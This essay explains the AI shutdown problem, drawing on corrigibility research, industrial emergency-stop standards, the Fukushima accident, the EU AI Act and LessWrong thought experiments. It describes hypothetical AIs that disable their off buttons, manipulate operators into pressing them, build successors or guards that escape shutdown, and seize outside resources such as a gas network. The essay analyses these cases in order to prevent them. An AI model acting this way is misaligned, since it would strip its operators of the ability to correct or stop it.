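# What it means to shut down an AI whose effects reach beyond its own hardware

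## Three things "shut down" can mean

The shutdown problem is the problem of building a capable AI that stops when its operators tell it to. AI safety researchers have worked on it since at least 2015, often using simplified mathematical models of an AI with a single off button. An AI that runs machines, writes other programs or pays people to do things is more complicated to shut down than a program on one computer, because the machines, programs and people can carry on after the AI's own computation has ended.

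In *Abortable plans*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2016) gives the example of an AI that is told to paint a car pink and starts by building microscopic machines that copy themselves and apply the paint. Partway through, the operators press the shutdown button. The AI saves itself to disk and takes no further action, but the microscopic machines may keep going, since the button stops only the AI. Have the operators shut the AI down?

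That depends on what they meant by it, and the possible meanings are different enough to need separate words.

A *halt* is the end of the AI's own computation. By this standard, the operators succeeded in shutting down the AI as soon as it was on the disk, regardless of what is happening to the car now.

A *halt with subagents* ends the AI's computation and every process that acts on its behalf. A subagent is a program, machine, copy or person that keeps pursuing a goal the AI gave it. The painting machines are subagents, and so is a contractor who has an order and an advance payment from the AI and doesn't know it has been shut down.

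An *abort* is a halt that also brings the effects already under way to a harmless end. It differs from a halt with subagents when those effects involve objects that have no goals, such as a steel beam on a crane hook. The beam is not a subagent, so the halt with subagents is complete once the AI and the crane stop, even though the beam is still hanging over the street.

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), which set out the shutdown problem in mathematical form, describes an AI that has begun to put up a building when the shutdown signal arrives. Should it let go of its heavy machinery instantly, which could endanger people nearby? Or should it abort the project by taking down everything it has started, which would require parts of the AI to stay active for hours or days? The more thorough stop is slower and requires more action from the AI. That is awkward because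 operators are most likely to press a shutdown button when something has gone wrong, and an abort leaves the cleanup to the system that went wrong.

### The button and the off state

*Shutdown problem* (Yudkowsky, 2016), an article on Arbital, a website explaining mathematics and AI alignment, divides the problem into two tasks. The first is to describe the off state by writing a goal that means "suspend yourself safely to disk" and nothing worse. The second is to build an agent that switches to that goal when someone presses a shutdown button, and that neither resists nor seeks the press. The focus here is the off state, but the button needs a short explanation because discussions of the off state use the same terms.

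Most of the models describe an AI by its *utility function*, a rule that gives each possible outcome a number. The *expected utility* of an action is the average of those numbers, weighted by the probability the AI assigns to each outcome if it takes that action. The AI picks the action with the highest expected utility. This doesn't require the AI to have desires in the human sense. Thornley (2024) points out in *The shutdown problem* that it is enough for the agent to act as if it knew about the button and wanted to achieve something.

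Yudkowsky's example of the button problem is an AI with the goal of bringing its user coffee. Suppose delivery scores 1, failure scores 0, and there is a 10% chance that someone presses the button on the way. Leaving the button alone then has an expected utility of 0.9. Disabling it first has an expected utility of 1, or 0.95 if the detour brings a 5% risk of spilling the cup, so the AI disables the button. The obvious repair is to give the AI some utility for shutting down when told to, but Soares and colleagues showed that the amount is hard to get right. If shutdown scores much below 1, the AI still gains by keeping the button unpressed. If it scores much above 1, the AI gains by getting someone to press it, perhaps by doing something harmful on purpose. They then examined utility indifference, which adds a correction term so that expected utility is the same with the button pressed or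 unpressed, whatever the AI does. The resulting agent obeys the button, but it will not give up even the smallest amount of utility to make sure that the machines it builds obey it too. It also has a reason to get its own button pressed whenever it receives bad news. Thornley's later theorems extend the worry to a wider class of agents and show that the more patient an agent is, the more utility it will give up now to influence whether anyone presses the button later.

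An AI has the wider property of *corrigibility* if it cooperates with being corrected, modified or shut down. For Soares and colleagues, this includes at least tolerating attempts to alter the system or turn it off, not deceiving or manipulating the programmers, and repairing a broken safety measure or reporting it. The system must also preserve the programmers' ability to shut it down as it builds new systems or rewrites itself. This last requirement extends the button problem to subagents.

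It is also where a description of the off state starts to get difficult, and the 2015 paper shows this rather neatly. In its simplest model the agent acts once, learns whether someone has pressed the button, and acts a second time. If someone has pressed it, the utility function for shutdown is:

*U*<sub>S</sub> = *c*<sub>high</sub> if the second action counts as shutting down, and *c*<sub>low</sub> otherwise,

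where *c*<sub>high</sub> is any number larger than *c*<sub>low</sub>. This formula rewards a halt and nothing more. An agent could use its first action to build a successor with no off button, use its second to switch itself off, and collect the full *c*<sub>high</sub>. So when Soares and colleagues move on to agents that can create other agents, they let the score depend on the first action as well. That makes room in the formula for a halt with subagents, but it does not settle what should go there. They assume that the programmers already have a suitable function, and a footnote concedes that the assumption is unrealistic, because defining safe shutdown is a difficult problem in its own right.

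An abort requires even more. Arbital's *Shutdown utility function*, a companion article, describes a goal of safely aborting all earlier plans and then suspending the AI with its log files intact, so that people can examine what it did. The article recommends working on plain shutdown first because it is easier.

Intent alignment might make all of these descriptions unnecessary. An AI is *intent-aligned* if it tries to do what its operator wants. Told to stop, it would try to stop in the way the operator had in mind, and it would have reason to ask about the beam if it was unsure. Thornley considers a stronger version, agents that always do what humans want, and accepts that they would shut down on request. But such agents are hard to create, because no simple formula captures the complexity of human preferences, and the engineers who oversee the training of the most capable systems have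 little idea what goes on inside them. A self-contained description of "off" would therefore be very valuable. It would have to work in an AI that understood what its operators meant but had no particular inclination to act on it.

### Is stopping the easy goal?

Such a description seems easy to find. Switching off is a single, local act by one system, while a takeover could, at the limit, cover the *reachable universe*, which is everything that something leaving Earth now, at up to the speed of light, could ever affect. An AI capable of a takeover could presumably also switch off, and such a modest goal seems simple to state.

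*Shutdown seeking AI* (Goldstein, 2024) defends a form of this intuition. It proposes building AIs whose only final goal is to be shut down, and making them useful by blocking shutdown until they complete their tasks. One claimed advantage is that shutdown is an easier goal to define than the plausible alternatives.

The contrary view is that a safe shutdown may be no easier to obtain than a takeover of everything the AI could reach. In *Shutdown problem*, Yudkowsky makes the weaker claim that shutdown is difficult because avoiding it helps with almost any goal, even fetching coffee. The stronger claim could be about any of three questions, which need separate answers: how far an AI must reach in order to stop, what a goal of being off would motivate it to do, and how hard it is to specify a harmless stop.

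If "shut down" means ending every effect the AI has had, the AI must be able to reach everything it ever set going, which could take as much power as a takeover. Read literally, this demand is impossible to meet, because the AI's processors have already warmed the room and people remember what it told them. A more sensible demand covers only subagents and dangerous effects. The reach required then depends on how far those have actually spread, not on how far the AI could have gone. For example, an AI that has only painted half a car needs to reach no further than the garage.

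A message may be enough to stop even distant subagents. Suppose the AI launches a probe at 90% of the speed of light, and a radio signal telling it to stop leaves Earth one year later. The signal catches the probe after nine years, nine light-years from Earth, and stops it if the probe is built to obey. If the AI built it without a receiver, somebody has to send something faster that can disable it, and do the same for every other probe like it. So the argument from reach has real force only if the AI has already acted on a large scale through subagents that do not take orders.

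The argument from motive applies even if the AI has no large operation in progress. The worry in Arbital is that an AI with the goal of being off might first create a subagent that uses all the matter in the universe to make sure nobody ever switches the AI back on. The arithmetic is the same as in the coffee example. Suppose the AI scores 1 if it stays off for good and 0 otherwise, and expects a one-in-a-thousand chance of being reactivated after a simple halt. A simple halt then has an expected score of 0.999. Building a guard that cuts the risk to one in a million raises the expected score to 0.999999, so the AI builds the guard, and a bigger guard would raise the score slightly more. *Entrenchment* is this continued effort to make an already achieved goal more certain or more lasting.

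The AI itself is off the whole time, so the guard's expansion is compatible with a halt, and only the stricter meanings of shutdown rule it out. The conclusion rests on two assumptions that a designer might be able to change. The first is that the goal rewards staying off, rather than only the act of switching off. The second is that the AI pursues gains in probability however small they become. If either assumption fails, the case for this particular route to a takeover is weaker.

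That leaves specification. A harmless stop is harder to specify than a goal that leads to a takeover, even though its consequences are supposed to be tiny. "Make as much steel as possible" would probably lead to a takeover if the AI were capable enough to pursue it without limit, though it doesn't mention taking over anything. The length of a goal's description is a poor guide to the size of its consequences. The word "harmless" has to cover whatever the AI happens to be doing when it is stopped, including things the designers never thought of. Soares and colleagues doubt that adding rules will fix this. They argue that a shutdown policy requiring the AI to dispose of dangerous materials seems open to solutions that satisfy the wording but defeat its purpose. Someone would also have to define "dangerous" and "disposal."

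Goldstein's claim can still hold if it is about a halt. Engineers can identify the end of a computation, which is very likely easier to define than, say, human welfare. A harmless stop does not necessarily require a complete account of human values either, since a short list of precautions might be enough for a factory or a building site. But the difficulty arises even when an AI's reach is small, as when it controls a single crane with a beam in the air.

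## Stopping an automated factory

Engineers had to define "stop" for cranes, presses and robots long before anyone worried about shutting down an AI. Their definitions are useful here because a factory machine poses the same problem as the beam over the street, in that it may be holding or heating something, or moving at speed, when the command arrives.

The usual starting point is IEC 60204-1, a standard for the electrical equipment of machines from the International Electrotechnical Commission. IEC (2021) applies it to groups of machines that work together as well as to single machines, so it covers a whole production line. The standard has three categories of stop, which the robot manufacturer Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* sets out roughly as follows:

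- *Category 0*: cut the power immediately.
- *Category 1*: bring the machine to a controlled stop, then cut the power.
- *Category 2*: bring the machine to a controlled stop and leave the power on.

A category 0 stop is the most abrupt and the simplest, but not necessarily the safest. Schneider Electric, which makes electrical equipment, describes it as an uncontrolled stop. Without power, a heavy saw blade coasts until friction stops it, whereas a powered motor can brake it much sooner. On ABB's IRC5 robot controller, according to the manual section *1.1.3 Protective stop and emergency stop*, a category 1 stop leaves the power on for about one second so that the motors can bring the arm to rest.

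Category 2 has the opposite weakness, because the stopped machine still has power and can start moving again. According to the motor manufacturer JVL, the European version of the standard allows only category 0 or category 1 for an emergency stop, and the choice between them depends on a risk assessment of the machine. The EU's Machinery Regulation allows a stop with the power left on where operations require it, provided that something monitors the machine and keeps it stopped.

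These categories describe what happens to the motors. None of them is the same as a halt, which ends an AI's computation and may leave every motor running.

### What an emergency stop has to do

A second standard, ISO 13850, covers the red emergency stop button. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015) defines an emergency stop as a function that a person triggers with a single action to avert or reduce hazards to people, or damage to the machine or work in progress. The function must override everything else the machine is doing, in every mode. It must stay in force until a person deliberately resets it, and the reset must not restart the machine.

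The emergency stop must not interfere with other protective functions, such as releasing trapped people or putting out fires. ISO notes that some equipment may therefore have to keep running, such as a magnetic chuck, a clamp that holds a piece of metal in place by magnetism. If the emergency stop cut the power to an electromagnetic chuck while the piece was spinning, the piece could fly across the room.

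ISO also requires the stop to create no additional hazards and to need no further intervention. Depending on the machine, that can mean choosing a particular rate of deceleration or following a shutdown sequence the designers planned. The stop may include new movements, such as reversing a roller that has caught someone's hand.

One clause, especially important for AI, requires designers to make the button safe enough to press without considering the effects. This is sensible because a worker whose colleague has a sleeve caught in a press has no time to think about side effects. The designers have to consider them in advance, for one particular machine, and the button triggers whatever they decided.

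Each stop button controls a section of the machinery that is fixed in advance, which ISO calls its span of control. Where machines work together, the Machinery Regulation requires the stop controls to be able to stop all related equipment if its continued operation may be dangerous. This is close to halting an AI along with its subagents, except that the regulation doesn't require the controls to stop equipment that can safely keep running.

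ISO does not require an emergency stop on machines where it would not reduce the risk. Under the Machinery Regulation, this can be either because the device would not shorten the stopping time or because it would not allow the special measures needed to deal with the danger.

### Energy left in the machine

A machine can still be dangerous after it has stopped and lost its power supply. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) addresses this in its rules on lockout, which means physically locking a machine's power off before anyone works on it. OSHA's *The control of hazardous energy (lockout/tagout)* counts a machine as energised if it is connected to an energy source or contains residual or stored energy. An unplugged robot is therefore still energised if one of its springs is under tension. OSHA lists capacitors, springs and pressurised cylinders among the parts of a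 robot that can store hazardous energy, and warns that an arm can drop on a worker when a hydraulic line loses pressure.

The lockout rules apply to servicing and maintenance rather than normal production, but they describe carefully how to make a machine safe. Before switching anything off, the worker must know what kind of energy the machine contains, how much there is and how to control it. The worker then shuts the machine down in an orderly way to avoid adding to the danger, isolates it from its energy sources and locks it. Push buttons do not count as isolation. After that, the worker must release, disconnect or restrain any dangerous energy that remains, check that the isolation has worked, and keep checking if the energy could build up again. In the terms used here, this whole procedure is an abort for a single machine, and switching off is an early step in it.

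Under the Machinery Regulation, if a machine loses power or its communication link, no moving part and no piece the machine is holding, such as the steel beam, may fall. Engineers can meet this requirement with brakes that need power to stay open, so they clamp shut when the power fails. The beam then stays in the air, which is safe for a while, but someone still has to lower it.

### An invented plant

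To see how the three meanings of shutdown differ across a whole site, consider an invented plant. All the details below are made up, including the numbers. A single AI runs the following:

- 40 robots, which lift panes of glass with suction grippers. The AI wrote their programs, but each robot stores its own copy.
- A glass furnace at about 1,500°C. A thermostat holds the temperature that the AI chose. The AI has to approve each load of sand, and the hopper holds enough for eight hours.
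- A chemical reactor that makes a coating for the glass in ten-hour batches. The reaction gives off heat, and a small controller runs the cooling pump at a rate that the AI chose.
- 12 driverless trucks on public roads. The AI gives them destinations, and they drive themselves.
- 300 open purchase orders, with five due for delivery each day.

The reactor is the most urgent item. Suppose it contains 10 tonnes of liquid, each kilogram of which needs 2,000 joules to warm by one degree, and the reaction gives off 1 megawatt, or a million joules per second. Without cooling, the temperature rises by:

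1,000,000 ÷ (10,000 × 2,000) = 0.05°C per second, or 3°C per minute.

If the vessel is safe up to 60°C above its normal temperature, the plant has 20 minutes. In practice it has less, because most reactions speed up as they get warmer.

The table assumes that nobody at the plant steps in and that suppliers and road authorities behave as usual. It uses "halt with subagents" in the strict sense, in which every program and machine working towards a target set by the AI stops immediately and the plant's ordering system withdraws every order.

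| Item | Type of stop | After one minute | After one day | After one year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 robots | Halt | Still moving panes | Idle with the power on, since no panes are arriving | Idle, but may move if something trips a sensor |
| | Halt with subagents | Motionless, with broken panes on the floor | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| | Abort | Panes set down, arms parked | Power off, stored energy released | Unchanged |
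| Glass furnace | Halt | Burners on | Burners on, no sand going in | Still burning gas if the supply lasts, lining uninspected |
| | Halt with subagents | Burners off, glass still molten | Glass too stiff to drain, lining starting to crack | Ruined, with a solid block of glass inside |
| | Abort | Burners on | Burners on while the glass drains | Empty, cold and intact |
| Reactor | Halt | Cooling normally | Batch finished, pump still running | Old chemicals inside, pump worn out or close to it |
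| | Halt with subagents | 3°C warmer | Has vented or burst | Site contaminated |
| | Abort | Reaction being stopped chemically, pump running | Cool and ready to drain | Empty and clean |
| 12 trucks | Halt | Driving to their destinations | Parked there, waiting for orders | Still there, or towed away |
| | Halt with subagents | Stationary in traffic, some after collisions | Towed away | In storage, with claims against the owner |
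| | Abort | Looking for safe places to stop | Back at the depot | Parked at the depot |
| 300 orders | Halt | All open | 5 delivered | All delivered, none paid for |
| | Halt with subagents | All withdrawn | Some goods arriving anyway | Disputes over half-made parts |
| | Abort | All open while the AI sorts them | Unneeded orders cancelled, fuel and coolant still on order | All settled |

A strict halt with subagents is far worse for the reactor than a plain halt because it switches off the cooling controller. The controller is a subagent by the definition used here, since it is a program pursuing a goal that the AI gave it. Someone could add an exception for cooling systems, but they would then need one for the thermostat and another for the trucks, which should keep driving just long enough to get out of traffic. Each exception is easy to write if one knows what would go wrong without it.

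The abort has the best results after a year, but after one minute it is hard to distinguish from disobedience, because the burners are still lit, the pump is running, the trucks are moving and all 300 orders are open. An operator who pressed the button because the AI was behaving strangely would have little reason to feel reassured.

A partial solution is to take the cleanup away from the AI. A valve that opens when it loses its signal could release a chemical that stops the reaction, and a separate controller with its own power supply could keep the pump running. The operators could then switch off the AI without trusting it to do anything else. This works well for the reactor, where the right response is simple and the engineers know it in advance, but less well for the purchase orders, because someone has to find out which ones the shutdown depends on. For example, the furnace needs gas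 until the glass has drained, so the gas order has to stay in place longer than most of the others.

The plant example gives little reason to think that stopping requires as much reach as a takeover. An abort uses the same pumps, trucks and messages that the AI was already using to run the plant. It does require knowledge of the plant and enough time while the equipment is still under control.

### A reactor that shut down correctly

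On 11 March 2011, a severe earthquake struck off the coast of Japan. Three of the six reactors at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station were running, and all three shut down automatically. Control rods went into the cores and ended the chain reactions, as designed.

The fuel went on producing heat. Splitting uranium leaves unstable atoms that keep decaying, and control rods can't stop that decay. Immediately after shutdown, this *decay heat* is about 6 to 7% of a reactor's full thermal power. Unit 1, the smallest of the three, had a full thermal power of about 1,380 megawatts, so it was still producing about 83 to 97 megawatts. At 90 megawatts, the fuel could boil away about 40 kilograms of water every second.

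Decay heat falls quickly at first and then slowly. After an hour it is around 1.5% of full power, or about 20 megawatts for Unit 1. After a day it is just under 0.5%, or about 6 megawatts, which is still enough to boil away more than 200 tonnes of water a day.

The earthquake had cut the station off from the electricity grid, so emergency diesel generators started up to power the cooling. Less than an hour later, a tsunami flooded most of them. Over the next few days the fuel in all three reactors overheated and melted, hydrogen explosions wrecked several of the buildings, and more than 100,000 people left their homes.

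The shutdown was not to blame for this. It cut the reactors' heat output by more than nine-tenths within seconds, and the accident would have been far worse without it. But it did not put the reactors into a safe state, one in which people could leave them unattended without causing harm. That required both stopping the chain reaction and keeping the cooling running, and the cooling needed electricity for much longer than the station had it.

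Unit 1 also shows how a precaution against one harm can cause another. Its backup cooler, the isolation condenser, could work without pumps. Steam from the reactor passed through pipes in a tank of water, condensed and flowed back. A broken pipe would have released radioactive steam, so the designers made the cooler's valves close if the leak-detection circuit lost power. The flood cut that power. Investigators later concluded that the valves had received the signal to close, although no leak had triggered it, which left the reactor without the cooler while its core was overheating.

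### Why "do nothing" is not an answer

Telling the AI to do nothing when someone presses the button doesn't avoid these problems, because a designer still has to choose which action counts as doing nothing. This is called the *null action*, and neither physics nor the AI's list of possible outputs determines which action it should be.

If one of the invented plant's robots is holding a 20-kilogram pane 1.5 metres out from its shoulder joint, "do nothing" could reasonably mean three things, and at least two of them can injure someone. It could mean applying no force, in which case the arm drops unless a brake catches it. It could mean not moving, but then the motor or brake has to supply about 294 newton-metres of torque (20 × 9.81 × 1.5) to hold the pane still, and more for the weight of the arm. It could also mean leaving the last command unchanged, in which case an arm that was swinging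 may keep swinging.

When a computer sends no signal, which seems like its obvious null action, the effect depends on how the receiving equipment is designed. The Machinery Regulation requires remote-controlled mobile machines to stop automatically if no validation signal arrives within a set time, so losing the signal stops them. The cooling pump needs the opposite arrangement and should keep running when it receives no signal. Engineers make this choice for each valve when they decide whether a loss of power should leave it open or closed. A fuel valve should usually close, while a cooling-water valve should usually open.

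An impact measure is a formula that penalises an AI for changing the world. AI researchers face the same choice when they design one, because the formula needs a baseline to compare the world with.

The people who chose each safe state in this section knew which harms mattered. They wanted the robot arm to stop because a moving arm can crush someone, and the pump to keep running because a hot vessel can burst. The Machinery Regulation allows the remote supervisor of a self-driving machine to stop it, start it, or move it "to a safe position and a safe state". The last option is included because a machine may stop somewhere dangerous. To make these choices, people needed to understand arms, pumps and vehicles, and to care about a fairly short list of injuries and losses.

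That is encouraging for anyone who hopes to specify a safe shutdown without an intent-aligned AI, because the engineers can write the specification. But it depends on the machine staying the same as the one they assessed. If an AI redesigned the coating process, the old shutdown sequence could become dangerous. The Machinery Regulation addresses this by forbidding control systems that change their own behaviour from taking a machine beyond its defined task and movement space. It also forbids the machine and its operators from changing its settings or rules in ways that could create a hazard, even while it is learning. These restrictions barely limit a factory robot's usefulness, but they could rule out much of what owners wanted from an AI whose value lies in finding new ways to do things.

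### The stop button in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act explicitly requires a safe state for systems it classes as high-risk. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people overseeing such a system must be able to intervene in its operation or interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that "allows the system to come to a halt in a safe state". They must also be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, and to disregard, override or reverse its output.

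These duties do not apply yet. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Article 14's wording, "halt in a safe state", is better than a simple demand for an off switch. In the invented plant, a button that ended the AI's computation and left the trucks, robots and burners running would bring the AI to a halt, but it would be hard to argue that this was "in a safe state". The article does not define a safe state, though, and it requires these powers only "as appropriate and proportionate".

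It does allow for providers who may not know what their AI will control. The provider can build the oversight measures into the system, identify measures for the customer to put in place, or both. A provider that sells the same AI to a glassworks and a dairy will probably need the second option, because the glassworks has to keep its furnace hot until the glass has drained and the dairy has to keep its milk cold.

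## A goal limited to one building

The EU's Machinery Regulation confines a learning machine to a defined task and space. A more ambitious version is to confine the AI's goal. If nothing outside its own factory affects an AI's utility, it would seem to have no reason to act anywhere else, and operators who wanted to stop it would have only one building to deal with.

At a meet-up in London in 2011, someone suggested giving an AI a goal limited to one building. Another participant pointed out that such an AI would probably turn the rest of the universe into a factory for improving its small area. The exchange inspired *The Friendly AI Game* (2011), a thread on LessWrong, a forum about AI and rationality. Players propose a utility function, and others explain how a superhuman AI with that function would do something terrible. DavidAgain, the user who had made the original suggestion, denied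 in the thread having presented it as a definite solution.

The objection is easier to see if the utility function is written out:

*U* = *f*(state of the factory)

This formula doesn't include the outside world. The AI therefore has no incentive to cause damage there for its own sake, but it isn't penalized for doing so, and it would accept any amount of outside damage in exchange for a tiny improvement inside the factory.

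Suppose the score of the AI in the invented glass plant is the fraction of the year that its furnace stays at the right temperature. Buying gas gives an expected score of 0.99, because the supply sometimes fails. Seizing the gas network and cutting off every other customer gives 0.995. The AI seizes the network, because the other customers' cold houses are outside the plant and don't affect its score.

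An AI with the goal of heating one building will break the law to secure gas only if it expects to get away with it. If the police would probably respond by turning off the furnace, breaking the law lowers the AI's expected score, so it buys gas instead. A local goal may therefore work tolerably well for a weak AI and become more dangerous as the AI becomes more capable, which is a bad property for a safety measure.

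Limiting the AI's goal to one building doesn't make the AI easy to stop. By the time the operators press the shutdown button, programs and contractors all over the gas network may be working to keep the building's furnace running. They are subagents of the AI even though the goal they serve is inside one building.

### Defining "shut down" in the game

Another entry in the thread made the goal small as well as local. A player called Dorikka proposed an AI that reaches its maximum possible utility by depositing $100 in a particular bank account, then shuts down. A second player, cousin_it, asked whether "shut down" meant that any microscopic machines the AI had built would have to stop too, or whether they could keep consuming the Earth.

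Dorikka answered that the AI must make itself unable to act, or even calculate, unless something outside acts on it in a specific way. The AI would stay halted until then, rather like an emergency stop, which under ISO's rule stays in force until a person resets it. This answer describes only the AI, though Dorikka assumed that the AI would control its machines and could shut them down as well.

A third player, roystgnr, asked how anyone would word that command. "Shut down anything you have control over", roystgnr wrote, "sounds like the sort of event we're trying to avoid." If "control" includes everything the AI could control, the command covers more as the AI becomes more capable. A very capable AI could take control of power stations and hospitals, so it would have to switch them off, and the badly worded command could have effects as large as a takeover's.

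Limiting the command to things the AI set going narrows it a lot, but it would still turn off the reactor's cooling in the hypothetical plant. Dorikka next suggested that the AI stop running code, writing code and sending signals. That wouldn't switch off any hospitals, but it is again only a halt, so the microscopic machines would keep eating.

Other players found ways for the $100 goal to go wrong. One of them, atucker, described an AI that stops just short of its target and builds a second AI to protect the money. The first AI then makes the final deposit and shuts down, as Dorikka's definition requires, while the second takes over the universe as a precaution. Nick Tarleton, crediting Carl Shulman, suggested that an AI with a 99.9% chance of success might start a nuclear war to distract anyone who could interfere. The AI would still meet its goal if the war destroyed the bank five minutes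 after the deposit. Dorikka replied that hacking a bank would be quicker and more reliable.

In the most down-to-earth entry, by a player called Johnicholas, the $100 arrives, but the owner now has to repay a loan at a ridiculous rate of interest and honour several contracts for disposing of toxic waste. The AI doesn't need any exotic technology to create these legal obligations, and halting it doesn't cancel them.

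### Limiting the effects instead

A local goal leaves the AI free to act anywhere. A stricter rule would forbid it from having effects outside its area, and a later entry in *The Friendly AI Game* proposed something close to this. Under that proposal, the AI could not influence anything outside a geographical region, make other AIs, or occupy more than a set amount of physical space.

The proposer saw that even the region would be hard to define. An AI confined to "France" might arrange for France to annex the rest of the world, and an AI confined by satellite coordinates might hack the satellites. The proposer suggested defining the region in several ways at once, so that the AI would have to defeat all of them.

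The reply was that moving even one molecule of air eventually changes things everywhere. An AI that followed the rule literally could therefore do nothing. To make the rule usable, someone has to decide which outside effects matter, and that requires the same kind of judgement as choosing a safe state for a crane. For a single factory, a list of forbidden emissions, movements and messages might be enough, but the list can't be worked out from the geographical boundary.

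### A boundary in the AI's model of the world

*What are the known difficulties with this alignment approach*, a later post on LessWrong, moves the boundary into the AI's model of the world. The model has to be divided into variables that each describe something in a particular place and that mean something to people. The post admits that this is a big assumption. The proposal then has three steps:

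1. Choose a *Markov blanket*, which is a set of variables that separates an inside from an outside. If you know the values of these variables, learning about the outside tells you nothing more about the inside. For a building, they would describe whatever crosses the walls, such as deliveries, heat and electricity. The region must include some machinery that the AI can control.
2. Write the goal as a small program that fits within the boundary. The post's example is a fusion power plant, represented as something that takes in water and produces helium and electricity.
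3. Make a copy of the model in which this program replaces everything inside the boundary. The AI then looks for actions that would make the real contents behave like the program.

One commenter pictured the region as a warehouse with construction robots and no people. The AI plans what happens in the warehouse and doesn't predict the consequences anywhere else. It wouldn't plan to seize the gas network, because the gas network isn't in the part of the model it uses for planning.

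The commenter first objected that the AI could meet the goal without building a fusion reactor, since a battery and a leaking balloon also produce electricity and helium. A better description of the reactor might fix that. The more serious objection was that a working reactor could leak radiation, and the AI would ignore deaths outside the warehouse because it isn't modelling the people there.

The designers could add a limit on radiation at the boundary. They would then have to think of toxic chemicals, waste heat, and magnets strong enough to disrupt nearby electronics. The AI might find it useful to build machines that copy themselves, and one of them might get out. Or it might write a second AI to help with the work, without considering what that AI would do elsewhere. Each of these risks needs its own limit, so people would still have to do much of the safety work under this proposal.

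Another participant asked, "Is that so bad?" and proposed instead giving the AI smaller tasks, such as designing the reactor's auxiliary power system, and having people and other AIs check every result. To keep the human reviewers alert, a separate AI could add obviously sabotaged designs to the queue, as airport security systems occasionally show screeners a fake image of a gun.

This is a good answer for hazards that a reviewer can recognise, and much of engineering already works this way. It is weaker when a dangerous step looks ordinary. The discussion gives the example of a maintenance plan that opens a vacuum chamber in a way that shoots a small nut out of the window like a bullet. The written step might be only "open vacuum valve 6", and a reviewer would have to work out the nut's path to see the problem.

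### Using the outside and ignoring it

The gas network and the leaking reactor are different failures, and fixing one can cause the other.

An AI that models the outside world can plan to use it. The glass plant's AI knows that its gas comes from a network, that other customers compete for the gas, and that it could cut them off. It may accurately predict that they would die, but this prediction doesn't affect its score. If its model left out the outside world, the AI couldn't plan to use the network.

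An AI that doesn't model the world outside its building can harm it without planning to. The warehouse AI gains nothing from radiation reaching the next street, but it doesn't try to avoid that either. Putting the street back into the model would let the AI predict the leak, but it would also let the AI find copper cable there that it could use.

To avoid both failures, the AI has to model the world outside the building and give some weight to leaving it unharmed, so its goal is no longer limited to the building.

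An AI that starts out ignoring the world outside its building could also end up modelling and using it, and this may be hard to prevent. Another objection to the warehouse proposal was that nothing stops the AI from developing its own world model. An AI running a factory has a good reason to develop one, since it has to predict deliveries. Once it has learned that certain emails are followed by lorries full of sand, it has begun to model the suppliers, and a better model of the suppliers gives better predictions about sand. The Markov blanket doesn't prevent this, because deliveries are among the variables on the boundary.

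The two failures also leave the operators with different problems when they want to abort. The AI that seized the gas network has a record of the programs it installed and the people it hired, so it could in principle recall them. The warehouse AI has no record of a machine that escaped through the ventilation. The operators would have to find the machine themselves, and their stop button, like the AI's model, might cover only the building.

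### How far a stop signal has to travel

Once something has left the building, the argument from reach applies, since a stop has to get at least as far as the thing being stopped. The argument applies even if the AI is already off, so it differs from a similar-sounding remark in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017) about an AI that resists. The paper suggests that switching off an advanced AI may be no easier than beating the program AlphaGo at Go.

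For ordinary objects, the extra reach is tiny. If a truck leaves the plant at 100 kilometres per hour and the operators send a radio signal an hour later, the truck is 100 kilometres away and travels only about another 9 millimetres before the signal arrives.

A fast spacecraft is much harder to catch. Suppose a probe leaves Earth at a fraction *β* of the speed of light, and a stop signal follows at the speed of light after a delay of *T* years. Measured by clocks on Earth, *t* years after launch the probe has travelled *βt* light-years and the signal has travelled *t* − *T*. They meet when these are equal:

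*βt* = *t* − *T*, so *t* = *T* ÷ (1 − *β*)

The distance from Earth at that moment is *βT* ÷ (1 − *β*) light-years. With a delay of one year, the results are as follows:

| Speed of probe, as a share of light speed | Years from launch until the signal catches it | Distance from Earth in light-years | Years from launch until Earth can receive confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 90% | 10 | 9 | 19 |
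| 99% | 100 | 99 | 199 |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 999 | 1,999 |

Going from 50% to 99% of light speed less than doubles the probe's speed, but it makes the pursuit 99 times as long, because the signal gains on the probe only by the difference between their speeds, which shrinks as the probe gets faster. The distance is also proportional to the delay.

Catching a probe that has no receiver takes longer because it requires a craft, which is slower than a signal. A craft travelling at 95% of light speed and leaving a year after a 90% probe would catch it 19 years after the probe's launch, about 17 light-years from Earth. If the probe travels at the highest speed anyone can achieve, no craft will ever catch it.

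### Departures that nothing can overtake

The formula leaves out the expansion of space but is accurate enough over a few thousand light-years. Over billions of light-years, expansion limits how far even a light signal can get.

Toby Ord's *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021) calculates this limit using the standard model of cosmology, in which the expansion of space keeps accelerating. Light leaving Earth now can eventually reach only places that are currently within 16.5 billion light-years. Ord calls this region the affectable universe. It is the reachable universe as defined here, and it contains roughly 20 billion galaxies. *A Map of the Universe* (2003) puts the boundary in a similar place, giving galaxies at the edge a redshift of 1.69, compared with Ord's 1.8. Redshift measures how much the expansion of space has stretched a galaxy's light.

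The radius of this region shrinks by about one light-year every year, and about three galaxies leave it each year on average, so some early departures can never be overtaken. Suppose an AI sends a message today to a galaxy that will leave the region in six months, telling a machine there to start building something. That message will eventually arrive, but a message sent at the same speed next year telling the machine to stop never will, because the space between the galaxies will be expanding too fast for it to cross the distance.

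A probe slower than light can also escape, but only if it is extremely fast or the delay is extremely long. According to Ord, a craft that travels at a constant fraction of light speed can reach that same fraction of the distance light can reach. The distances that follow are measured by where the galaxies are now. A stop signal sent *T* years after launch stays about *T* light-years behind a light signal sent at launch. A probe moving at a fraction *β* of light speed falls further behind the signal sent at launch, but never by more than (1 − *β*) × 16.5 billion light-years. If that limit is no more than *T* light-years, the stop signal never catches the probe.

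Cosmic expansion would not prevent a probe travelling at 99% of light speed from being stopped after a one-year delay. For expansion to put it out of reach, the probe would need a head start of about 165 million years. With a head start of only one year, it would have to travel within about 6 parts in 100 billion of the speed of light.

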